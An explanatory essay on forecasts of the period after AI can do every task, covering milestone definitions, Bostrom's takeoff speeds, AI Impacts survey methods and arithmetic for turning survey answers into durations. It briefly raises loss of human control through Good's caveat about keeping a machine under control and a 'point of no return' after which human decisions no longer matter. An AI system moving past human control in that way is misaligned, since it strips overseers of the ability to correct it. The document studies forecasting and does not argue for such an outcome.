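# What expert forecasts say happens after machines can do every task

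## Which milestone starts the clock, and what would end the period

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) usually give a year in which machines will match or outdo people across some broad range of work. Forecasters arrive at that year by surveying experts, extrapolating trends in computing power or test scores, or pooling bets on prediction markets. Some also ask how fast the machines would improve after that, how fast businesses would put them to work, and what would happen to output, jobs and pay. Their answers range from a transition of months to one of many decades. Part of that spread is real disagreement about technology and economics, and the rest arises because forecasters use different events to mark the start and end of the transition.

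### Where the question came from

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

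Good's argument implies that machines would keep improving, but not how quickly. It doesn't rule out that each round of improvement would be harder than the one before, in which case progress could continue for a long time without an explosion. It also covers only thinking, not who would build the factories.

Half a century later the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted the possibilities by speed in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His subject was takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to his chapter on the subject, gives his three cases: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The guide also sets out the equation behind them:

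rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it with a given effort. At first people supply the effort, but the AI gradually supplies more of it, so optimization power grows with the system's intelligence. In the simple case where effort is proportional to intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially if recalcitrance is constant and faster if recalcitrance falls. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel out and intelligence grows at a steady pace. Good's reasoning explains why optimization power would grow, but he left open how recalcitrance would change.

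Later writers distinguish two kinds of explosion. An intelligence explosion now means a feedback loop in which AI does the research that improves AI, so that progress speeds up sharply. It is called a software intelligence explosion if better algorithms alone drive the loop while the stock of computer chips stays roughly fixed. An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour, including the robots, power plants and chip factories needed for the next round of growth. It has to wait for materials to be mined, shipped and assembled, whereas a software intelligence explosion could in principle run inside existing data centres. Either kind of explosion could occur without the other, at least for a time.

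### All tasks and all occupations

The largest survey of AI researchers uses two milestones, and both include physical work. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). Some estimated when the world would reach high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated the date of full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecasts give even odds of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL only by 2116, although the two milestones look similar on paper because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

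Under these definitions, machines must work unaided, so a surgeon with an excellent robot assistant does not count. A machine that drives a truck perfectly but costs more than a driver's wages does not count either, because the machines must also be cheaper than human workers. Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," which means the test is whether machines could do the work, not whether they are doing it. The FAOL definition goes further by requiring only that the machines could be built, so the world could reach full automation of labor in this sense while every truck on the road still has a human driver.

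It makes sense to leave adoption out of the question because adoption depends on law, prices, unions, customers' habits and how often equipment is replaced, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of these. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that shape AI's course. However, answers to this narrower question don't indicate when anyone's job would change.

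Respondents also had to ignore aspects of work for which being human is intrinsically an advantage, such as serving on a jury, the survey's example. If such cases counted, defendants' right to human jurors could postpone the milestone forever, however capable machines became. Some paid work could therefore survive HLMI because customers want a person or the law requires one, and the forecast date does not depend on how much such work remains.

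### A sequence that covers thinking only

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, avoids the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) where it needs precision, because people define it in so many ways. It uses a sequence of narrower milestones instead. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives each milestone a hypothetical test in which the system is dropped into the present day.

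| Milestone | What the AI can do | The test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace the entire coding staff of an AI company | With 5% of the company's computing power, it keeps the work going as fast as human coders without AI would |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Fully automate research on AI software | With 1% of the computing power, it chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff who all match the best human researcher; it also qualifies as an automated coder |
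| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Equal or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Far outdo the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | It could do the same 95% of remote jobs, at a level twice as far above the best human as that human is above the median professional |

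In a later update, the AI Futures Project described the automated coder as an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Zvi Mowshowitz reports on his blog, thezvi, that the project now expects a SAR, which is in the lower half of the ladder, during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

None of these thresholds requires a robot. A person can do a remote job through a screen, and the automated coder and the SAR do only software research. HLMI and FAOL also require physical work. The tasks in the survey by Grace and colleagues include installing the wiring in a house, and the occupations include truck driver and surgeon, so a machine that could only think would reach neither milestone, however intelligent it was.

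The milestones in the two vocabularies therefore have no fixed order. Superintelligence in the AI Futures sense could arrive years before HLMI if mental work turned out to be easier to automate than physical work such as wiring houses. It could also arrive after HLMI if robots proved cheap and capable while the best human minds stayed hard to beat. HLMI also requires machines to cost less than human workers, whereas the TED-AI test limits only computing power, requiring the system to be able to do any tenth of the remote jobs in question with half of the country's AI-relevant computing capacity.

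A forecast's label also doesn't reliably identify the milestone it predicts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, lists the competing definitions. An older survey used "HLMI" for machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical human, which is a far lower bar than every task. OpenAI's charter ties AGI to "most economically valuable work", while the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI. Forecasters define "transformative AI" by its effects, as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, so a forecast date for it already includes part of the aftermath.

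### Three clocks

Once the starting milestone is fixed, three different intervals can pass for "the period after".

The capability clock measures takeoff, the period from machines that can do all tasks to machines far beyond human ability. Bostrom's slow, moderate and fast cases refer only to this period. Its end point again depends on wording. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines it as machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions", which may mean vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. A robot surgeon no more skilled than a human one, at a hundredth of the cost, would meet this definition. It would not meet the AI Futures definition of ASI, which concerns quality and does not cover surgery.

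The adoption period runs from when machines can do every task to when they actually do them. Some work will probably always stay with people, so the period has no natural end. A forecaster therefore has to choose a threshold, such as machines taking over nine-tenths of all working hours.

The output clock runs from adoption to faster economic growth and changed incomes. The usual mark for growth is explosive growth, in which world output grows by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. At 30% a year output doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. The usual measure for incomes is the labour share, the part of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital. Total pay can rise even as the labour share falls. If national income triples from 100 to 300 while the labour share drops from 60% to 25%, total pay rises from 60 to 75, although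 the owners of capital gain far more.

Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right. When American factories electrified, for example, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. They also note that AI might spread faster than electricity did, because software can spread quickly (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch) and capable AI could help to deploy itself.

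These two precedents measure different things. Opening an account takes a minute and changes nothing about how a firm is organized, whereas the factory figure includes the time electric power took to raise productivity. ChatGPT's growth is therefore evidence that access to AI spreads quickly, but much weaker evidence about how soon AI would take over the work.

Even careful readers confuse capability with deployment. The summary of the RAND report describes the survey's FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. This contradicts the survey's wording, which did not ask respondents about deployment. The mistake is easy to make because a deployment requirement would explain why the FAOL date is so late. The report discloses that language models drafted most of its text and that human researchers checked it.

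Some forecasters use end points that none of the three clocks measure. Mowshowitz lists several, including the time until a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the course of events. That point could come early on the capability clock, long before economists saw it in the growth figures.

### One forecast, several lengths

Suppose a forecaster expects HLMI in 2040 and, when pressed, says what else they expect and when. The dates in this example are invented and only show the arithmetic.

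| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2034 | TED-AI: machines match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| 2036 | ASI: machines far outdo the best humans at those tasks |
| 2040 | HLMI: machines can do every task, physical ones included, better and more cheaply |
| 2045 | Machines are vastly better than humans at all professions |
| 2060 | Machines in fact do nine-tenths of the work that people did in 2040 |
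| 2070 | World output grows by 30% a year, and the labour share has fallen from 60% to 25% |

The same forecast dates give different lengths for the period after machines can do every task, depending on which milestone ends it. On the capability clock, the period lasts five years, from 2040 to 2045, which is a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's terms. Counting until adoption gives twenty years, and counting until explosive growth gives thirty, of which the output clock proper covers the last ten.

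The choice of starting point matters as much as the choice of endpoint. Counted from TED-AI, the same intervals become 11, 26 and 36 years. Taking both ends from the AI Futures sequence, TED-AI to ASI, gives two years. Starting at HLMI and ending at ASI gives minus four, because in this scenario superintelligence arrives before robots that can wire a house.

The events don't have to come in this order. Growth could pick up well before machines do nine-tenths of the work, since partial automation already raises output, and an industrial explosion might begin in a few sectors while most offices and hospitals have changed little. Automating industry can also speed up AI development. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the announcement of the AI Futures model, says that it includes growth in a project's computing power but leaves out the automation of hardware research, chip production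 and the wider economy. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, therefore puts the odds of a takeoff within three years higher than the model does. He reasons that those processes have longer lead times than software research, but that a year might be enough for them to make a substantial difference.

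## Reading the gap between all tasks and all occupations in the surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The table shows the years in which the respondents' combined forecasts reach a 50% chance of HLMI and of FAOL.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
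| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues give the dates for the first three surveys. AI Impacts ran the fourth in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The table's dates for the fourth survey come from a news report by the Hungarian site Portfolio.hu, which puts HLMI in the 2022 survey at 2059 instead of 2060. AI Impacts also used 2059 in its first write-up of the 2022 survey, so the difference is no reason to doubt the news report.

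On a literal reading of the definitions, machines should be able to do every job at nearly the same time as they can do every task (HLMI). The 56 years in the last column may therefore not be a good measure of how long it would take to get from HLMI in 2042 to machines that can do every job.

### How answers become dates

The respondents were researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. In 2022 AI Impacts drew them from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it added four more venues. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two, so the wider sample doesn't explain why the dates forecast in 2023 were so much earlier.

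Most of the people invited did not reply. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts collected 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and got responses from 15% of those. For 2024, Portfolio.hu reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, a rate of 10%. The organizers then removed people they had invited by mistake. They suspect that the sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

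Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of this kind may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Some researchers also decline because they object to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in the Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the 2023 questions and declined because many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Grace and colleagues checked for participation bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates, but such a check cannot detect people who refused because of their opinions. The mix of respondents matters for the dates because, in the first three surveys, researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America.

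Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 30 and 90% within 80. The analysts fitted a gamma distribution, which is often used for waiting times, to the three points. Its cumulative probability starts at zero today and rises towards 100%. The curve has only two parameters, shape and scale, so it usually passes near the three answers without hitting all of them.

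The analysts then averaged the curves, not the dates. If F₁(t), F₂(t) and so on are the respondents' probabilities that the milestone arrives within t years, the combined forecast is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the published date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

This gives people with very late dates a good deal of influence. Suppose 40% of respondents put almost no probability on FAOL in the next few centuries. The other 60% must then average 83% before the combined curve reaches 50%. The median respondent's own date can be quite different from the combined curve's. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, gives median answers for FAOL of 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. The combined curve from the same survey reached 50% after 120 years. This 20-year difference doesn't require anyone to have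 changed their mind, though some of it may come from the format of the question.

If the FAOL date depends on late answers, that would also help explain why it changes so much between surveys. Between 2016 and 2022 it moved 28 years later, while the HLMI date moved one year earlier. In the following survey, the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier. The gap widened and then narrowed mainly because of these changes in the FAOL date.

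The published curves have 95% confidence intervals, and the interval for HLMI is narrower in 2023 than in 2022. Grace and colleagues explain that the larger sample locates the average more precisely and that individual forecasts did not converge. AI Impacts notes in its summary that "individuals disagreed a lot". AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced that Tom Adamczewski had reanalysed the 2023 data and released his code, so readers can try other ways of combining the answers.

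### How far the wording moves the dates

AI Impacts tested the effect of question wording within the surveys. It asked half of the respondents in how many years an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. It asked the other half for the probability that the event would happen within fixed numbers of years, which were 10, 20 and 40 for HLMI in 2023.

Respondents were randomly assigned to one of two question formats, both with the same definition of HLMI. The 50% date was 17 years away for those who supplied years, but 34 years away for those who supplied probabilities for fixed years. Combining the two gives 24 years, which is the basis for the headline date of 2047. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

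This effect can't have produced the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because the published dates for both milestones combine both formats. But it does show that a change as small as the question format can move such a forecast by decades. The FAOL date is probably more fragile than the HLMI date, because the fixed years usually went no further than 50 years ahead, whereas the 2023 FAOL forecast reaches 50% only after 93 years. If AI Impacts used the usual years for FAOL, many people in the fixed-years half never indicated when they would give it even odds, and their 50% dates come from extending a fitted curve past the last year they were asked about.

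Other answers in the same surveys varied less with the wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, on the survey's methods, points out that of four differently worded questions about extinction or similarly bad outcomes in 2023, three produced a median probability of 5% and one produced 10%. This consistency makes it harder to attribute respondents' very different answers about HLMI and FAOL to carelessness.

### What could explain the gap

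According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which reproduces the survey's results page, different participants answered the HLMI and FAOL questions. In 2023 there were 1,714 answers for HLMI and 774 for FAOL. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so large groups should hold much the same views on average, and the gap is unlikely to come from having more sceptics in the FAOL group. FAOL also came more than half a century later in all four surveys, whereas chance differences between the groups would sometimes have put it first. The low response rates don't explain the gap either, since any bias they introduce should affect both groups alike.

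HLMI respondents also had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL question lacked this assumption, so respondents could allow for a war or an economic collapse that stopped research, which would make their forecast dates later.

The 2023 figures allow a rough check on how much of the gap this could explain. The HLMI forecast reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. A simple curve on which the chance of still being without HLMI halves every 24 years passes close to both points, and it gives a 33% chance of HLMI by 2037. The FAOL forecast for 2037 was 10%. If disruption accounted for the whole difference, it would have to prevent about 70% of the successes otherwise expected by that year:

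1 − 0.10 / 0.33 ≈ 0.70

So respondents would have to think it more likely than not that some catastrophe will derail research within fourteen years. Their other answers don't suggest such pessimism. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that HLMI's long-run effect on humanity would be extremely bad. That outcome is worse than an interruption of science, and a few respondents may well have had war or collapse in mind, but the missing assumption probably explains only a small part of the gap.

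The questions that came before FAOL are a more promising explanation. Respondents first estimated when machines could fully take over each of four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then thought of an existing occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and gave dates for it. So they had already given dates for one of the hardest cases when they reached the question about all occupations, and the date for all occupations can't be earlier than the date for any one of them.

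HLMI respondents did no such exercise. They faced the same problem, since HLMI isn't reached until machines can do the hardest task, but nothing prompted them to look for that task. Suppose there are ten kinds of work, and each has a 90% chance of being automatable by some year, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Someone who bases their answer on one typical kind of work might say 90%, while someone who goes through the list would give a much lower figure. If this explanation is right, the HLMI date is too early by the respondents' own standards, and the FAOL date reflects more careful thought.

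One result seems to favour the HLMI date instead. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they entered it. If progress continues at a constant rate, their median answer implies human-level performance in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But the estimate is for single research areas, and reaching human level in one area requires much less than doing every task or every job.

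If the earlier questions cause the gap, that would explain why it has persisted, because AI Impacts kept the questionnaire very similar from one survey to the next. AI Impacts could test this by asking some respondents the FAOL question without first asking about single occupations, and by asking the HLMI group to name the hardest task before they answer. If the earlier questions are responsible, the two dates should move closer together.

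Physical work is another possible explanation. The definitions of both milestones include it, but the phrase "machine intelligence" might make people think of software, while truck drivers and surgeons make them think of robots. The FAOL group would then be allowing for slow progress in robotics that the HLMI group had overlooked. The forecasts for individual milestones only partly support this. Grace and colleagues plot truck driving among the near-term milestones, on a chart marked from 2025 to 2035. House wiring and surgery are on another chart, marked from 2050 to 2150, so respondents evidently considered some physical work hard. But they evidently considered research hard too, since the same chart includes proving publishable mathematical theorems and working as an AI researcher, neither of which needs a body.

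Respondents may also have estimated when full automation would be adopted rather than when it would be feasible, despite the instruction. "Full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which nobody works, and anyone who imagined that economy would add decades for adoption. This explanation is hard to rule out because AI Impacts collected dates but not the reasoning behind them. Even if it were correct, the gap would not measure adoption, because some of the FAOL group would have dated adoption and others feasibility, in unknown proportions.

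Grace and colleagues consider several of these possibilities but conclude, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts." They add that if HLMI and FAOL refer to the same event, the difference looks like a framing effect, though respondents may see the two as less closely connected than the researchers do. Portfolio.hu reports that the organizers of the 2024 survey also find it unclear why the difference is so large, and that the definitions and wording may contribute.

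Mowshowitz's *AI Impacts Survey* considers the dates for all tasks and all occupations together and finds the combination bizarre. He asks whether respondents really expect AI to do everything better than people and the world to then "effectively sit on that for several generations". He points out that for much of that time, machines would also be doing AI research better and more cheaply than humans. He guesses that respondents chose not to think very hard about what would follow. The LessWrong copy of the post, *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, also considers whether they expect humans to bar AI from fully taking over.

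Mowshowitz is right that the combined forecasts make no sense. If machines can do every task from 2047, there is no occupation left for them to master by 2116. But this doesn't show that any single respondent was incoherent, because nobody gave both dates. A person who answered 2047 for HLMI might have answered 2050 for FAOL, or might have noticed the conflict and given a later date for HLMI. A ban on AI would explain a delay in using machines, but respondents were told to ignore such delays in both definitions.

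### Why the gap is not a waiting time

Even if the definitions allowed a long wait between the two milestones, subtracting one published date from the other would not give its length. An example with three invented forecasters shows why. The figures are the number of years from now until each forecaster sees a 50% chance that the milestone has been reached.

| Forecaster | HLMI | FAOL | Own gap |
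|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| B | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| C | 90 | 92 | 2 |
| Median | 20 | 92 | 2 |

The median forecast for FAOL is 72 years later than the median for HLMI, yet two of the three forecasters expect FAOL within two years after HLMI, and none expects a gap of 72 years. The HLMI median is B's forecast and the FAOL median is C's, so the 72-year difference comes from comparing two people with very different forecasts.

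Averaging the forecasters' curves, as AI Impacts does, can give a different gap from taking medians, even when the forecasts are the same. Suppose the probability each forecaster gives to a milestone still being unmet halves every time the period shown in the table passes, so that A gives HLMI a 50% chance within 10 years and 75% within 20. The averaged curves then cross 50% after about 23 years for HLMI and 46 for FAOL, so the gap is about 23 years instead of 72. In the surveys, however, different people answered the HLMI and FAOL questions, so personal gaps like those in the table can't be calculated.

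The same thing can happen within one person's forecast. Imagine a forecaster who gives a 40% chance that both milestones arrive in 2040, a 40% chance that both arrive in 2110, and a 20% chance that HLMI arrives in 2040 and FAOL in 2110. Her median date for HLMI is 2040, because she gives it a 60% chance of arriving by then. Her median date for FAOL is 2110, because she gives it only a 40% chance of arriving by 2040. These medians are 70 years apart, even though she gives an 80% chance that the milestones arrive together and expects an average wait of 14 years between them.

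The published gap also depends on which probability a reader picks. In 2023 the forecasts reached 10% in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for FAOL, a gap of ten years. At 50% the gap was 69 years. Because it varies this much with the probability chosen, the gap doesn't measure how long the world would wait between the milestones, and its narrowing from 104 years in 2022 to 56 in 2024 isn't evidence that researchers have come to expect a quicker transition.

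Because the two definitions describe nearly the same event, the FAOL answers still provide a second estimate of when it will happen. Quoting only the HLMI date leaves that estimate out. In its first report on the 2022 survey, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, AI Impacts acknowledged that omitting the FAOL data from its headline date was biased.

The 2023 survey's figures allow an estimate of how much leaving out the FAOL forecast changes the date. The probability that the milestone has not been reached halves roughly every 24 years in the HLMI forecast and every 93 years in the FAOL forecast. Averaging the two forecasts equally gives a 50% chance by about 2067. Weighting them by the number of people who answered each question gives about 2057. Neither date is an official result, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one weighting to the other. A reader who counts from 2047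 on the basis of the survey is using only the earlier of its two forecasts.

To learn how long researchers expect the aftermath to last, surveyors have to fix a starting point and ask each person what follows it. AI Impacts did this in some separate questions, asking respondents to suppose that HLMI exists and say what they would expect two and thirty years later.

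## Turning survey answers about the aftermath into durations

Surveyors can ask how likely an outcome is within a fixed number of years after human-level AI, which avoids the problem with subtracting one date from another. Each answer gives a probability for one interval, and two such answers are enough to estimate a duration. Two survey teams have asked AI researchers about the same two intervals, two years and thirty years.

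### Superintelligence within two years or thirty

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013. Of the roughly 550 people invited from four groups, 170 responded. The survey used the older, lower bar for HLMI, machines that match a typical human in most professions. Respondents assumed that such machines would exist and estimated the chance that, within two years and within thirty years after that, there would be "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions".

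| Group | Responses | Response rate | Median, 2 years | Median, 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 10% | 60% |
| Attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 5% | 50% |
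| All | 170 | 31% | 10% | 75% |

The overall 30-year figure of 75% is higher than the median in three of the four groups. People from the general-intelligence conferences gave 42% of the responses, and they were by far the most confident. Müller and Bostrom describe them as committed to the view that the field should return to building general AI. Müller and Bostrom had also organized or hosted the conferences that supplied the first two groups, which probably helped those groups' response rates. A few people belonged to more than one group and are counted in each.

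According to the paper's abstract, experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after human-level AI. That is true of the pooled responses, but the most-cited authors gave only even odds of superintelligence within 30 years, and only 29 of them answered.

### Three questions about an explosion

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) includes three questions about what follows high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In the first, respondents estimated the chance that machine intelligence would dramatically increase the rate of global technological improvement, for example by a factor of ten. The median answers were 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty. In the second, they estimated the chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions. The median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

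The third question asks about an argument rather than an event. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Respondents rated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct, and the median answer was "about even chance" (41–60%).

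Grace and colleagues found the same medians in 2023. The 2016 medians were also the same, except that the 30-year chance of vastly better machines was then 50%. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion overall but gave it substantial credence.

A middle answer of "even chance" can hide much disagreement. In 2022, 20% of respondents found the argument quite unlikely to be correct, 26% unlikely, 26% likely and 7% quite likely. Only 21% chose the middle option. (An appendix chart in the paper by Grace and colleagues pairs these labels with the wrong probabilities, such as "quite likely" with 0–20%. AI Impacts' own results page pairs them correctly.) *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, who were also divided over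 whether an intelligence explosion is possible and when it might happen.

### From two probabilities to a number of years

To find when the chance reaches 50%, a reader has to draw a curve through the two answers. One convenient choice is the log-logistic curve, which starts at zero and can have a long tail. It works with odds, the chance that the event has happened divided by the chance that it hasn't:

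F(t) / [1 − F(t)] = (t / m)ᵏ

F(t) is the probability that the event happens within t years, m is the number of years until that probability reaches 50%, and k sets how quickly the probability rises.

For machines vastly better at all professions, 10% at two years is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11, and 60% at thirty years is odds of 1.5. The odds therefore grow 13.5-fold while the time grows 15-fold, which gives k:

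k = ln 13.5 / ln 15 ≈ 0.96

m = 30 / 1.5^(1/0.96) ≈ 20 years

| Question | 2 years | 30 years | Even odds after about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology improves dramatically faster (AI Impacts, 2022 and 2023) | 20% | 80% | 8 years |
| Machines vastly better at all professions (AI Impacts, 2022 and 2023) | 10% | 60% | 20 years |
| The same question in 2016 | 10% | 50% | 30 years |
| Superintelligence, all responses (Müller and Bostrom) | 10% | 75% | 12 years |

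The same calculation gives 7 years for respondents from the general-intelligence conferences and 30 years for the most-cited authors, so the result depends more on which experts are asked than on almost any choice of method.

The 8-year figure is roughly consistent with the answers to the question about the argument. The curve through 20% and 80% gives 39% at five years, just below the 41–60% bracket that the median respondent chose. The two questions are not equivalent, though, because the argument says only that the loop "could" speed up progress.

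### How much depends on the curve

A simpler curve would assume that the event is equally likely in every year, given that it hasn't happened yet. Fitted to the first answer alone, 10% within two years, it implies a 79% chance within thirty:

1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.79

The median respondent gave a 10% chance at two years and a 60% chance at 30 years. If the yearly chance is constant, the first answer implies even odds after 13 years and the second implies even odds after 23. A curve fitted to the second answer alone gives 6% at two years instead of 10%. No constant yearly chance fits both answers, because together they imply about 5% a year at first and an average of about 3% a year over the following 28 years.

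Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting a curve to each response and then combining the curves both take judgement. Here the 50% point depends little on the choice of curve, because the answer of 60% at thirty years is already close to it. Two other standard curves that pass through both answers, the lognormal and the Weibull, put the 50% point at 19 and 21 years. The 90% point varies much more. It comes after about 95 years on the Weibull curve and about 190 on the log-logistic, and the answers give no reason to prefer either curve. The log-logistic curve also has an infinite average, so no one should quote an "average expected wait" from these surveys.

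All these curves also assume that the event eventually happens. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 35% chance that machines never become vastly better than people, and that otherwise the chance that it hasn't happened yet halves about every 8 years. That respondent would also answer 10% for two years and 60% for thirty. They would give even odds of it happening within 17 years, close to the earlier results, but if it happens at all, they expect it to take about 8 years. A reader planning for a world in which superintelligence does arrive would want the 8-year figure. Two probabilities aren't enough to distinguish a slow transition from a quick one that may never start, so a third question, about the chance that it ever happens, would help.

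Some respondents may also have expected the great acceleration to come before HLMI, since machines could speed up research a good deal while still being unable to do surgery or wire houses. It isn't clear how these respondents should have answered a question about an increase within two years *after* HLMI. If they gave a low number because the increase would already be over, the 20% makes the acceleration look later than they expect.

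### Whose duration it is

The 20 years are not necessarily anyone's forecast, because the medians at two and thirty years may come from different respondents. The means at two and thirty years, however, both lie on the average of all the respondents' curves, and AI Impacts combines its HLMI forecasts by the same kind of averaging. Müller and Bostrom give means of 19% and 62% for their whole sample. A log-logistic curve through those means reaches 50% after 15 years, compared with 12 years for a curve through the whole sample's medians. The answers at thirty years had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, so many of them must have been far from both the mean and the median.

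Some conclusions follow from the survey answers without fitting a curve. At least half of the respondents to the AI Impacts surveys gave a chance of 10% or less that machines would be vastly better within two years of HLMI. At least half also gave a chance of 60% or more for within thirty years, so each of those people would reach a 50% chance in less than thirty years. In Bostrom's terms for takeoff speeds, at least half of respondents therefore considered a fast takeoff improbable, and at least half thought a wait of many decades less likely than not.

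### Polls and platforms that ask for dates

Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% thought that there is already AGI, defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Another 24.3% expected it within two years. For superintelligence, 5.9% thought that it already exists, 20.6% expected it in six to ten years, and 12.7% expected it in more than 25 years.

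These dates are counted from today, so they don't give the interval between the two milestones. But anyone who believes that superintelligence exists should believe that AGI does too, so at least 17 or so of the 103 think the interval has begun but not ended. It would have been worth asking those people how long they expect it to last.

The poll is weak evidence for other reasons too. With 103 respondents, chance can shift a share near 50% by about ten percentage points. The poll was open to anyone who had contributed to an AI paper, including preprints, which is a looser standard than recent publication at a leading venue. Also, 26.2% answered that AI capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself repeatedly with little human help, already exists. Fewer respondents thought that AGI already exists, which suggests that some interpreted "recursive self-improvement" loosely.

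Forecasting platforms have a similar limitation when they publish only an arrival date. Grace and colleagues note that on Metaculus, where anyone can enter forecasts, the median date for the first general AI system moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. This moves the expected start of the aftermath earlier but doesn't change its expected length.

### Do the answers fit the dates?

Putting the durations on a calendar takes some care, because medians of lopsided waiting times don't add up. The 2023 forecast for HLMI reaches 50% in 2047, and adding 8 and 20 years gives 2055 and 2067. But either wait can be much longer than its median and cannot be much shorter, so the combined wait tends to be longer than the sum. If the chance of still being without HLMI halves every 24 years, as it roughly does in that forecast, and the wait afterwards is independent of it, even odds come later:

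| Event | Medians added | Curves combined |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2047 | 2047 |
| Technology improves about ten times faster | 2055 | about 2065 |
| Machines vastly better at all professions | 2067 | about 2082 |
| FAOL | 2116 | 2116 |

Treating the wait after HLMI as independent of HLMI's arrival date is a guess. Someone who expects HLMI early because software is advancing quickly may also expect a short wait afterwards, while someone who expects it late may think cheap, abundant hardware will shorten the wait by then.

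On either calculation, technology speeds up about half a century or more before machines could do every job. If progress ran at ten times its old pace from 2065 to 2116, the world would make about 500 years' worth of progress at the old rate before anyone could build a machine for the last occupation.

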